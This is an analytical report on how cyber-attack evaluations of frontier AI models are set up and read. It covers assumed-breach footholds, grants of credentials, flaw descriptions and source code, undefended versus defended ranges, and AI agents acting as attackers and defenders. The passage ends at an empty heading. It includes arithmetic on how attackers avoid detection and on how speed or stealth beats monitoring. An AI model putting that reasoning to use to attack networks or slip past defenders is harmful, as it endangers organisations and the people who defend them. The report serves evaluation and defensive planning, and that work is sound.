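CISA (2024) describes another test, of a large federal agency, in which the red team's first foothold did not let it reach the whole network. The team entered through an unpatched web server and took over the entire section of the network behind it, which ran the Solaris operating system, but it lacked the credentials to move from there into the agency's Windows network. While trying to cross, the team also ran a phishing campaign, and one employee's mistake gave it a foothold on a Windows workstation. From there it took over the whole Windows domain without the defenders noticing.

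If this had been an assumed-breach test, the result would have depended on which machine the organisers chose. The same team could have taken over the domain from the Windows workstation, but might have remained stuck on the Solaris server. CISA thinks a real attacker could probably have continued from there by guessing passwords for a long time or obtaining credentials elsewhere. The team later showed that it could cross between the two networks once it had Windows credentials, but it needed the second foothold to get them.

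### From a foothold to an attack from outside

How much starting inside the network raises the success rate depends on how often the model could get in by itself. The newer Mythos checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 60% of attempts from its foothold there. If it could get into such a network 20% of the time, it would complete 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of attacks from outside, so the foothold would raise its success rate fivefold. If it could get in 90% of the time, it would complete 54%, and the foothold would raise the rate by only about a tenth.

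A low rate per company can still mean near-certain success for an attacker with many targets. If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attacks is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker with a 12% chance of success at each of 20 targets has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.88²⁰) of succeeding at least once, and can expect to succeed at two or three of them.

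| Chance of getting in | Chance of a complete attack on one target | Chance of at least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 20% | 12% | 92% |
| 90% | 54% | Over 99.9% |

At a 1% chance of entry, the attacker would need about 425 targets to reach the same 92%.

The part of the attack that the ranges measure is cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, or about $425. With a 20% chance of entry, an attacker who tried 20 networks would get into about four, and running Mythos Preview once in each would cost around $1,700. The cost of getting in would be extra and could easily exceed the cost of the runs.

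These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 60% is uncertain because six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88% (95% confidence interval). With a 20% chance of entry, the success rate from outside could then be about 5% to 18%.

The ten attempts were also all on the same simulated network, The Last Ones. They show how consistently the model beats that network, but 20 real companies would have different weaknesses. Some might be easier to attack than The Last Ones, and others might have no route to the objective.

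Real targets are also not independent. Suppose the attacker relies on one software flaw that has a 20% chance of working at all 20 companies and otherwise works at none. His chance of at least one success falls from 92% to about 20%, because 80% of the time he can't get in anywhere. If the flaw works, he completes the attack at 12 companies on average.

Finally, the calculation assumes that every foothold is equally useful, but the federal test shows that this is wrong. Suppose an attacker gets into 20% of networks, but three-quarters of those footholds are in sections with no route to the objective. Only 5% of attempts then lead to a useful foothold, so the attacker completes 3% of attacks instead of 12%. A better calculation would multiply the chance of gaining each type of foothold by the chance of success from it, then add up the results.

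Some tests of individual skills are relevant to the chance of entry. In CVE-Bench, which OpenAI runs on its models, the model attacks web applications over a network without seeing their source code. Many intrusions start this way, but every application in the test has a flaw to find, so the score does not account for companies that have patched their applications. Irregular tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit unknown flaws in current products, and it solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%. That figure would be a poor estimate of the chance of entry, since real attackers can often use flaws that are already known, as both CISA teams did.

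On OpenAI's own simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 trials, and GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios. By the formula for repeated attempts, a model with a 12% chance of success per trial would pass a scenario 87% of the time. The pass rate therefore measures what a model can do with repeated fresh starts, which a real attacker may not get after a failed attempt.

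### The case for and against assumed breach

AISI starts its models inside the network because it reasons that attackers have many ways to get in, and recent data on real breaches support this. The 2026 edition of a yearly study by Verizon, the US telecommunications company, covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Security Point Break (2026). Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier, and by abusing credentials in 13%.

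Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that stolen credentials had been the most common way in throughout the study's 19-year history. Some of their decline reflects a change in method, because Verizon began counting pretexting, in which attackers deceive people with an invented story, separately. In the 2024 edition, nearly 38% of breaches involved compromised credentials, according to Security Management's *Verizon DBIR* (2024). A company that planned only for stolen passwords in 2024 would have been badly prepared for the attacks two years later. Planning for an intruder who is already inside makes sense whichever route is most common that year.

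Verizon counts only breaches that happened and classifies them by how they began, so these percentages don't measure the missing chance of entry. If attackers exploited flaws at 100 companies, the share of breaches that began with a flaw could be the same whether they had tried 200 companies or 100,000.

Some attackers, such as malicious employees, don't need to break in. Others can enter through another organisation. CISA's team used the federal agency's trusted connections to move into partner organisations' networks without having to break their outer defences. A criminal who already has a foothold could also hand it to a model and have it carry out the rest of the attack. The AI Security Institute was referring to this last case when it wrote of attackers who direct models and provide them with network access. For all of these attackers, a test that starts inside the network is close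 to the right test, as long as its foothold resembles theirs.

One argument against assumed breach is that readers may take the result as evidence that the model can break in. AISI does state in its conclusions that the model started with access. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it limited its judgement to small, weakly secured networks that the model could already access.

Assumed-breach tests also don't measure how well a defender keeps attackers out. Under the simple multiplication, halving the chance of entry reduces successful attacks as much as halving the chance of success inside. A company that cut the chance of entry from 90% to 20% would reduce the overall rate from 54% to 12%, but its score on an assumed-breach test would not change.

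Assuming a breach therefore makes sense for planning a defence, but it is a poor way to estimate how often attacks from outside will succeed. Testers could serve both purposes by starting the model outside and giving it a foothold only if it fails to get in by a fixed deadline, as European bank testers do.

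## How much do granted credentials and inside information change the result?

Besides a foothold, testers can give a model four kinds of help. A working login lets it use a system as one of its users. A description of a flaw means it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Source code shows it how the target's software works. A map or hint narrows its search, for example by giving a server's address or the type of flaw to look for.

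Researchers have studied the effect of the description most. It has raised success rates as much as thirteenfold, but it helps newer models much less, and in one case it made an agent do worse. The effect of logins and source code is harder to judge because the main benchmarks don't run the same task with and without them.

### The same flaws with and without a description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early version of this experiment. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 was tested on 15 "one-day" flaws in real software, meaning flaws that are already public but that the target has not yet patched. The agent had five attempts at each flaw. It exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when given the public description, but only one (7%) without it.

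The missing description made the flaws harder to exploit as well as harder to find. Without it, the agent identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If the description had helped only with finding flaws, the agent should have exploited about four of them. The agent also didn't search longer to compensate, averaging 21 actions without the description and 24 with it. Fang and colleagues suspect that the limit on how much text GPT-4 could handle at once was partly responsible.

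Fifteen flaws is a small sample, but 13 against 1 is too large a difference to attribute to chance. The condition can be left out when others repeat the result. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the 87% in its summary of the study but not the 7%. It mentions that the flaws were already public, but it classes the attacker's knowledge as "Black-box" even though GPT-4 had the description of each flaw.

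A better agent can make up for some of the missing information. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, withheld the descriptions of the flaws but had one agent plan the attack and call on others to carry it out. This team of agents did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agents. According to *xOffense* (2025), it exploited up to 42% of 14 flaws within five attempts, and 18% on a single attempt. Fang and colleagues used different flaws, so the 42% can't be compared directly with their 7%.

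### Benchmarks with levels of information

Three benchmarks have since made the amount of information given to the AI a standard setting: *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) and *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

| Benchmark | Flaws | What the model always receives | What the levels add |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 critical flaws in web applications | The application's address and eight possible goals, one of which comes with an ordinary user's login; no source code | Nothing, or the public description |
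| BountyBench | 40 flaws in 25 systems, each of which earned its finder a reward | Source code, and logins where the system has them | Nothing; the type of weakness; the type and the title of the report; or the full report |
| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects | Source code | Level 0: nothing. Level 1: a description. Level 2: also where the program crashes. Level 3: also the fix |

Published figures for CVE-Bench differ on how much the description helped. Zhu and colleagues report in their results section that agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o exploited up to 13% of the flaws without the description and 25% with it, but their introduction gives 13% as the best result with the description. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists two rates for each setting in the original study: 8.0% and 10.0% without the description, and 7.0% and 12.5% with it. Out of 40 flaws, the description therefore helped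 agents exploit about five more according to the results section, and about one more according to the higher rates in *CyberEvolver*. A later audit found problems with how the benchmark judged success, so *CyberEvolver* uses a revised version.

One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues found from its logs that it had discovered and exploited easier flaws than the ones described. A description can therefore help an agent but also direct it to one flaw, when a real attacker could use any. OpenAI later tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench with neither descriptions nor source code, according to *CyberEvolver*, so that score should be compared with the original results without descriptions.

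In CyberGym, the agent has to write an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. Such an input proves that the flaw exists but is not yet a working attack. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0, about 9.4% at level 1, and more at levels 2 and 3. The description added at level 1 raised its success rate less than threefold, a much smaller effect than Fang and colleagues found. One reason may be that these flaws are hard to trigger even when the model knows about them, so finding them is a smaller part of the problem.

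CyberGym scores have risen quickly. The best result in the original paper was 22.0%, from GPT-5 on a sample of 300 flaws. *CyberGym Benchmark*, an online summary of later results, lists 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview and 88.45% for Microsoft's MDASH system, both from May 2026. Both are level 1 scores, which measure how well a system reproduces a flaw from a description, not how often it would discover one. Scores this high also make models hard to tell apart, and CyberGym is not among the five cyber evaluations Anthropic reports for the later Claude Opus 5.

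*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in two settings, one with much more information than the other. In the easier setting, the agent received an input that triggers the flaw, along with the record of the crash, and only had to write a repair. In the harder setting, it received only the source code and the tools to build and run the program, and had to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it.

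| Model | Given the trigger and crash record | From the code alone, any flaw | From the code alone, the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |

The first two models attempted 615 tasks and the others an expanded set of 920, so small differences between the two groups mean little. But stronger models clearly gain less from the extra information, because they can find much of it themselves. It made Opus 4.5 more than four times as successful, and GPT-5.4 only about a third more successful.

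A larger budget can also make up for some missing information. Each run in the table had a budget of $10. When Shi and colleagues removed that limit, Opus 4.6's score rose from 37.9% to 62.6% in the harder setting but only from 84.1% to 85.8% in the easier one. A test with a small budget will therefore overstate how much the information matters to a well-funded attacker.

The last two columns show how much the definition of success matters when testers withhold the description. GPT-5.4 found and repaired some flaw in 65.9% of tasks, but it repaired the intended flaw in only 22.2%. CyberGym's level 0 counts only the intended flaw, so it understates how often a model finds something an attacker could use. However, a crash alone is not an attack, so some of the extra flaws might be useless to an attacker.

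### One agent at four levels

BountyBench is the clearest example of the same agent producing very different headline results. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to three attempts at each of the 40 tasks. The agent had the source code and any logins at every information level. The main results table gives success rates only for the lowest and highest levels, but other tables give the rewards the agent would have earned and what it cost to run.

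| Added information | Success rate | Rewards | Cost of all 40 tasks | Headline this level alone would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% (2 of 40) | $1,025 | $203 | "AI fails 95% of tests to find flaws in real software" |
| Type of weakness | – | $3,575 | $180 | "AI earns $3,575 in bug bounties for $180" |
| Type and report title | – | – | $169 | – |
| Full report | 67.5% (27 of 40) | – | $63 | "AI exploits two-thirds of flaws in real software" |

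Each headline would be accurate, but readers who each saw a different one would come away with very different views of the agent. The agent also cost less to run as it received more information, presumably because it had less searching to do.

The report alone does not account for the whole rise from 2 to 27. At the highest level, the agent also received a program that checks whether an attack has worked, and any other details it needed, such as the identifier of the record it had to delete. This extra help makes the report look more useful than it was. However, an agent with the report had to exploit the flaw it described, while an agent without added information could succeed by finding any of the known flaws in that version of the software, which makes the report look less useful than it was.

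Six of the eight agents that Zhang and colleagues tested earned more when they were told the type of flaw, but two earned less. The total for one of those two, which ran on Gemini 2.5, fell from $1,080 to $125. Because rewards for finding these flaws range from $40 to over $30,000, a single flaw can change a total a great deal, so these drops are only weak evidence that such hints do harm.

An attacker could also guess the type of weakness, so granting this hint mainly saves him money. Zhang and colleagues note that there are fewer than 1,000 recognised types, so somebody could run an agent once for each. The Claude agent cost about $4.50 per task with this hint, so trying every type on one system would cost at most about $4,500. That is a lot to spend on a small website but very little to spend on a bank.

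### An account and source code on a real system

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models both an account and source code when it tested one of its own systems. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a test copy of its research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud service. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. AISI assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access to one virtual machine and wanted to reach other people's data or steal credentials.

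The staff used the models in three ways. They had a coding agent read the platform's private source code and report weaknesses. They let an autonomous agent attack the test copy, starting with a researcher's access. A security researcher also worked with a model interactively, approving each action before it ran.

The second and third methods both uncovered a serious, previously unknown misconfiguration. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. One model found this route for less than £150 in usage fees, and fees for the whole project totalled less than £1,000. The institute's engineers could follow the route once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

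Reading the source code produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than the model had rated them or could not be exploited in practice. Some were trade-offs the institute had made deliberately, and others were already handled by another part of the code, which the model had not checked. Only engineers who knew the platform well could identify the real problems, so this method took the most human time even though it was the easiest to set up. The bill for running the models does not include that time.

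An attacker would have less sorting to do, since they need only one exploitable flaw and can try each candidate in turn. But every failed attempt might lead to detection. In the exercise, a basic commercial alert system detected nothing, while more advanced monitoring flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour.

The institute did not repeat the exercise without the account or the code, so it can't tell how much either one helped. The £150 is roughly the cost of getting from a researcher's account to other people's data, so it doesn't measure the cost of an attack from outside.

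Models can sometimes succeed without source code if they have a copy of the finished program. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview developed working attacks from 8 of 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser, whose source code is public. It also developed complete attacks from 8 of 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not available. The Windows result shows that a model can succeed without source code, but the two tasks differ in too many ways for the similar rates to show that source code makes no difference. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, provides further evidence. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

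### Could an attacker have obtained it?

Real attackers have some of this information, and withholding it can make them look weaker than they are. A grant therefore does not always inflate the result, and the strictest test is not always the most realistic. A good place to start with each of the four grants is the European Central Bank's fairness test for bank exercises, which is whether an advanced attacker could have obtained the same information.

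A **login** is often easy to get. Many websites let anybody register, and an ordinary customer's account may be all an attacker needs. In one BountyBench task, any user could delete another user's project. Criminals also trade stolen logins, and Verizon's breach figures show that attackers still use them. A test that withholds an ordinary account would therefore understate what these attackers can do. An administrator's account, or an employee's account at a particular organisation, is much harder to get. A test that grants either one overstates what outsiders can do, but it can still be a fair test of what malicious staff can do.

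Once somebody discloses a flaw, its description is public. Wang and colleagues note that attackers routinely study published fixes to work out how to attack systems that haven't installed them. Results from tests that give the model a description are therefore the right ones for claims about such systems. The description is useless against a company that has installed the fix, so the attacker's speed matters. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 disclosed flaws. If models shorten that time, a company that takes a month to install fixes will face more attackers who have both the description and a working attack.

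For an undisclosed flaw, no public description exists, so a test that supplies one says little about the chance that a model would find the flaw. An estimate for attackers in general has to combine the two situations. If a share *q* of the flaws an attacker tries have a public report, his success rate is roughly:

*q* × rate with the report + (1 − *q*) × rate without it

At the BountyBench agent's success rates of 67.5% with a report and 5.0% without one, an attacker who has reports for one flaw in ten would succeed about 11% of the time, and one who has reports for half would succeed about 36% of the time. Attackers can raise this share, *q*, by targeting companies that are slow to install fixes.

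A model may also have read about a flaw during training, which gives it a description the testers didn't intend to provide. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen material about those flaws, so it built a new set of 20 more recent ones, on which Astra scored 39.0%, according to noze. The newer flaws may be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Wang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues each found no statistically significant difference, on their own benchmarks, between flaws disclosed before a model's training data ends and those disclosed after.

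Anyone can download the **source code** of open-source software. CVE-Bench uses only open-source applications but withholds their code, so it understates what an attacker could do after recognising which application a company runs. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra found an unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database, and any attacker could read that code too. For commercial software such as Windows, an attacker can usually get the finished program and study that instead. Providing source code goes furthest beyond a real outsider's access when a company writes the software for itself and runs it only on its own servers, because an outsider normally has neither the code nor a copy of the program. The AI Security Institute's platform code was private in this way.

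A **map or hint** can be anything from public knowledge to a closely guarded secret. Testers give little away by supplying the address of a public website, since outsiders can usually find it. A plan of the internal network gives away more, because an attacker would normally have to break in and explore to get it, which takes time and may set off alarms. BountyBench's third level supplies the title of a flaw report. Such a title exists only because somebody has already found the flaw, so supplying it is fair only if the report is public.

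Claims about a model's ability often leave unclear what access it needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". That access could be a free download, which almost anyone could supply, or an employee's account, which most attackers would have to steal first.

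## What changes when nobody is defending the network?

When nobody is defending the network, an attacker can act conspicuously and still keep every machine it takes over. With defenders present, it could lose its foothold after a single conspicuous action, so it also has to stay unnoticed throughout the attack. Scores from undefended networks don't measure that added difficulty.

Reports on AI tests often use "defended" for three things. Preventive controls, such as software updates, strong passwords and barriers between parts of a network, make an attack harder whether or not anyone is watching. Automatic detection is software that searches logs and network traffic for signs of an attack and raises alerts. Response is what people or other software then do, such as disconnecting a machine or changing a stolen password. Alerts don't stop an attacker unless a person or program acts on them.

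### Which defences recent tests included

The Last Ones had weak preventive controls and no detection or response. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its Doing Life and Zero Energy ranges stronger controls, and Doing Life's antivirus software also detects some attacks.

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* introduces a benchmark of the same name, in which models attack real products such as phones, databases and web services. Where possible, the products keep their usual protections. Nobody tries to catch the model, though Irregular says it could later add "detection pressure", which would require the model to reach its objective without setting off alerts.

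Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) scores 18 models partly on how far they got in a "live, defended" company network. The word "defended" can mislead, because the consultancy describes using the network's intrusion-detection sensors to check what each model had actually done, not to stop it. Claude Mythos gained administrator control in every attempt that began with a login, and it also succeeded from outside without one. A real security team could have used the same sensor records to remove it from the network.

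*Autonomous Adversary* (Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a live network with endpoint protection, software on each machine that looks for malicious activity. *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) and the experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues went further by having AI agents defend the network.

| Test | Preventive controls | Automatic detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | None | None |
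| FrontierCyber | The products' own protections | None that counts against the model | None |
| Booz Allen | A "production-grade" company network | Sensors, used for scoring | None described |
| Zheng and Zhu | A Windows server | An AI agent that reads the logs | A detected action fails |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Varied, and the defenders could add more | Monitoring software and AI agents | AI agents that block the attacker and change passwords |

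### Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on three test suites. FrontierCyber had 226 challenges. In each, the model started from a fixed position and had to achieve a specific goal, such as reading a protected file, with no planted flaw to find and no hints about the route. CyScenarioBench had ten long attacks that the model had to carry out from start to finish. The 22 Atomic Challenges were short tasks that each tested one skill.

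| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

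The zero on Elite challenges is weaker evidence of a limit than it looks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports only seven of them, and a model that could solve a fifth of such challenges would still fail all seven about 21% of the time. The difficulty bands are also predictions, which Irregular makes before any model attempts the challenges, based on factors such as how closely experts have already examined the code and how strong the protections are. These predictions were rough, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium.

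Evasion is the only skill whose score barely changed from Sol to Astra, even though Astra had plenty of room to improve on it. Sol already scored 94% on network attack simulation, so Astra could hardly improve there. But the evasion score probably comes from few tasks. If Irregular split the 22 tasks evenly among the three skills, about seven tested evasion.

Astra's other gains would still help it against a defended network, even though it evades detection only about as often as Sol. Suppose that a successful attack requires the model to both complete a CyScenarioBench scenario and evade detection, and that the two are independent. Sol would then succeed in 0.27 × 0.51 = 14% of attempts and Astra in 0.59 × 0.52 = 31%. The defence roughly halves both rates, so Astra still succeeds about twice as often as Sol. This is only an illustration, because an average over short evasion tasks may be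 a poor guide to the chance of staying hidden throughout a long attack.

The need to stay hidden probably adds more difficulty to easy steps of an attack than to hard ones. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system in which experts rate the difficulty of each step on several skills, including operational security, or staying hidden. The overall score gives most weight to the hardest skill. A step rated 3.0 for developing an attack and 1.9 for staying hidden gets 3.2 overall, so stealth adds only 0.2. In a worked example based on the methods of APT29, a group widely attributed to Russian intelligence, a technically simple data-collection step scored 0.8, and most of that came from the need to stay hidden. These scores are expert ratings, not measured detection rates, but if they are about right, removing the defenders helps most with attacks made up of many easy steps.

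Irregular did not define the "fully hardened" targets that Astra failed to attack. The phrase most likely refers to preventive controls, since FrontierCyber has no defenders. One such control is a browser's sandbox, which contains malicious code. In one of Irregular's cases, Astra found a flaw in a common browser's software and used it to run its own code, but the testers had switched off the sandbox. With the usual settings, Astra would have needed another flaw to escape it. Updates alone apparently don't make a target "fully hardened", because Astra also found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app change text messages it only had permission to read.

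### The arithmetic of getting caught

Even a small risk at each step adds up over a long attack. If defenders have a chance *d* of catching and stopping the attacker at each of *n* steps, independently of the other steps, the share of attempts that get through is:

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

The following results use the 32 steps in The Last Ones. The last column multiplies the share by 60%, the rate at which the newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range with nobody defending it.

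| Chance of being stopped at each step | Attempts that escape the defenders | Attempts that also reach the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 1% | 72% | 43% |
| 2% | 52% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

Unless *d* is measured, a 60% success rate on an undefended range could mean anything from almost 0% to 60% on a defended one.

The steps are not really independent, though, and this can greatly change how many attacks get through. A company where nobody reads the alerts will miss every step, while a good security team has a chance of catching each one. Suppose that half of all companies never stop anything and the other half stop 20% of steps. The average is still 10% per step, but about 50% of attacks get through instead of 3%, because the first half of companies stop none of them.

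Differences in risk between steps, by contrast, lower the attacker's chance of getting through. If 31 of the steps carry no risk and the remaining one has a 64% chance of getting the attacker caught, the average is still 2% per step, but only 36% of attempts get through, compared with 52% when every step carries the same risk. Repeated alerts can also raise the risk of being caught, since an analyst who dismisses the first may investigate after the third.

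Speed helps an attacker because it gives defenders less time to detect and stop the attack. Suppose the risk of detection builds up by the hour instead of by the step, and 52% of attacks go undetected if they take the 20 hours a human expert would need for The Last Ones. An attacker who works four times as fast is exposed for only five hours and goes undetected about 85% of the time. Speed also helps after an alert. If the security team takes two hours to react and the attacker is 90 minutes from the objective, the attacker reaches it before the team can respond. However, rapid activity may be easier to notice.

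A patient attacker instead gives up speed to lower the risk of detection. If working slowly halves that risk from 2% to 1% per step, the share of attempts that go undetected rises from 52% to 72%. But if the attack now takes 30 days and there is a 1% chance each day that somebody finds the intruder by other means, the share falls to 54%, barely above the original 52%. Attackers can also combine the two approaches. In Irregular's APT29 example, they begin quickly and openly against many targets, then switch to quieter tools on the few victims worth the effort.

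### Experiments with active defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. In 60-minute sessions without a defender, it captured all 6 flags on the 6-machine network and 20 of 30 on the 30-machine network, according to the paper's results table. (The introduction gives 100% for both.) The researchers then tried a defender on a single machine, a defender on every machine, and one central defender with full control of all the machines.

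A defender on a single machine made little difference. The attacker still captured 4 of the 6 flags on the small network and 18 to 21 of the 30 on the large one. The results table lists one of these defenders at 33% success, even though the attacker captured the same number of flags as it had without a defender, because the table counts every flag the attacker missed as a success for the defence.

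The attacker captured no flags on either network when every machine had its own defender or one defender controlled them all. On the larger network, the defenders achieved this by blocking traffic so broadly that every server became unreachable. A company could not do that to its own website or payment system for long. The score counted only the flags the defenders protected, so they lost no points for shutting everything down. They also blocked the traffic before the attacker had established itself, so the result mostly shows the effect of preventive controls, not of catching an intruder.

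The researchers used two more complex simulations to test detection and response more directly. The defender had a map of the network, administrator passwords, access to the monitoring systems and a 30-minute head start. Real defenders also know their networks, but they don't usually know that an attack will begin in half an hour, which is why European bank tests keep the blue team uninformed.

| Network and defender | Duration | Machines taken over |
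|---|---|---|
| Company, no defender | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company, Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company, smaller model | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations, no defender, first session | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Two organisations, no defender, all sessions | About 48 h | All |
| Two organisations, Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two organisations, smaller model | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

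On the company network, the Opus defender slowed the attacker to about a third of its earlier speed but still lost control of the domain. It had changed the domain's passwords but left the monitoring system poorly protected, and the attacker recovered a new administrator password from the monitoring records. The smaller model noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus, so it would have ranked first in a test that scored only detection. But the smaller model then failed to change the passwords that mattered and eventually locked itself out of its own machine, so its faster detection achieved nothing.

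On the other network, which simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency, the attacker went from complete control without a defender to none with one, but this exaggerates the defenders' effect. The undefended attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions, while both defended sessions lasted less than seven hours. It is fairer to compare them with the first undefended session, in which the attacker took three machines. The smaller model's defence was also poorly targeted, and the attacker failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. The Opus defender deserves more credit for its result. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later, and the attacker spent the remaining six hours trying unsuccessfully to get around the block. Still, each pairing of defender and network ran only once.

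In Zheng and Zhu's experiment, the attacker and defender take turns on a Windows server that the attacker has already entered. After each action, the defending agent examines the logs and a third agent judges whether the defender has caught the attack. If it has, the attacker must try something else before its 8 to 12 rounds run out. The weakest defender has no detection rules and must pick out the attack from ordinary activity. The middle one has four detection rules and logs with no ordinary activity, and the strongest also has information about the attacker's usual methods.

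The attacker reached its objective in 79% of attempts overall, compared with 39% for PentestGPT, an earlier hacking agent. Its success rate fell with each stronger defender. The design helps the attacker in some ways. It receives the judge's explanation of why it was caught, which a real attacker would often have to guess, and when caught, it loses a round instead of its foothold. But the two sides take turns, so the defender has time to examine every action and the attacker gains nothing from speed. The two stronger defenders also have an easier job than a real security team, which has to find an attack among the normal work of thousands of employees.

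Both experiments set software against software. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*, reports that human defenders at Standoff, a Russian cyber exercise, spent eight hours facing hackers who had AI assistants. That is closer to what a company's security team might face, but results from such an exercise depend on the hackers' skill as well as the AI.

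### How much undefended ranges say about real organisations

One view is that tests on undefended ranges reveal little about attacks on large firms, which often have security teams and round-the-clock monitoring. AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. There is also some evidence that monitoring would have detected attacks by earlier models. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an online summary of work by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that in spring 2026 the centre thought AI attacks set off noticeable alerts and were relatively easy to detect. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Irregular's evasion scores give little sign that Astra is better than Sol at staying hidden.

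This argument is right about firms that respond well to alerts, but size is a poor guide to which firms those are. British regulators found poorly tuned monitoring even among financial firms in 2025, and one of the two infrastructure operators that CISA's red teams attacked detected nothing. Many smaller organisations have no security team. An undefended range is a reasonable model of their detection and response, even if its other weaknesses differ from theirs.

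Attackers who can choose their victims will also do best against weakly defended networks. Suppose an attacker has footholds in 20 networks, of which 15 stop 10% of steps and 5 stop none. With the 60% success rate from The Last Ones, the attacker can expect to reach the objective in three of the undefended networks and about 0.3 of the defended ones. The undefended quarter of the networks therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the successes. The undefended score poorly predicts the outcome for most of these companies but gives a fairly good idea of the total damage.

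Machine-speed attacks may also be too fast for even good security teams. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, argues that defences still work largely at human speed and that companies should let AI agents take limited defensive actions on their own. The timings from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give this some support. In the company network that the smaller model defended, the attacker had stolen the credentials of every account in the domain after 1 hour and 44 minutes, so a team that took two hours to respond to its first alert would have been too late to prevent the theft.

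But defenders can also act at machine speed. On the network of 6 machines, the central AI defender secured everything within three minutes, while an unopposed attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag. It is hard to let software act that quickly on systems a business depends on, because in the same experiments servers became unreachable and a defender locked itself out. AISI plans to build ranges with endpoint detection and real-time incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. To test the speed argument fairly, such a range would have to penalise defenders for interrupting normal business as well as for letting the attacker through.

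## What did the Zero Energy test of December 2026 show?

Zero Energy is the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, working without human help, had taken control of the network's most sensitive part in every run they completed. This is strong evidence that the models can get past good security controls inside a network when nobody responds to the attack. The evidence that they could have broken in from outside is much weaker, because a setup error let them skip that stage.

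### The range

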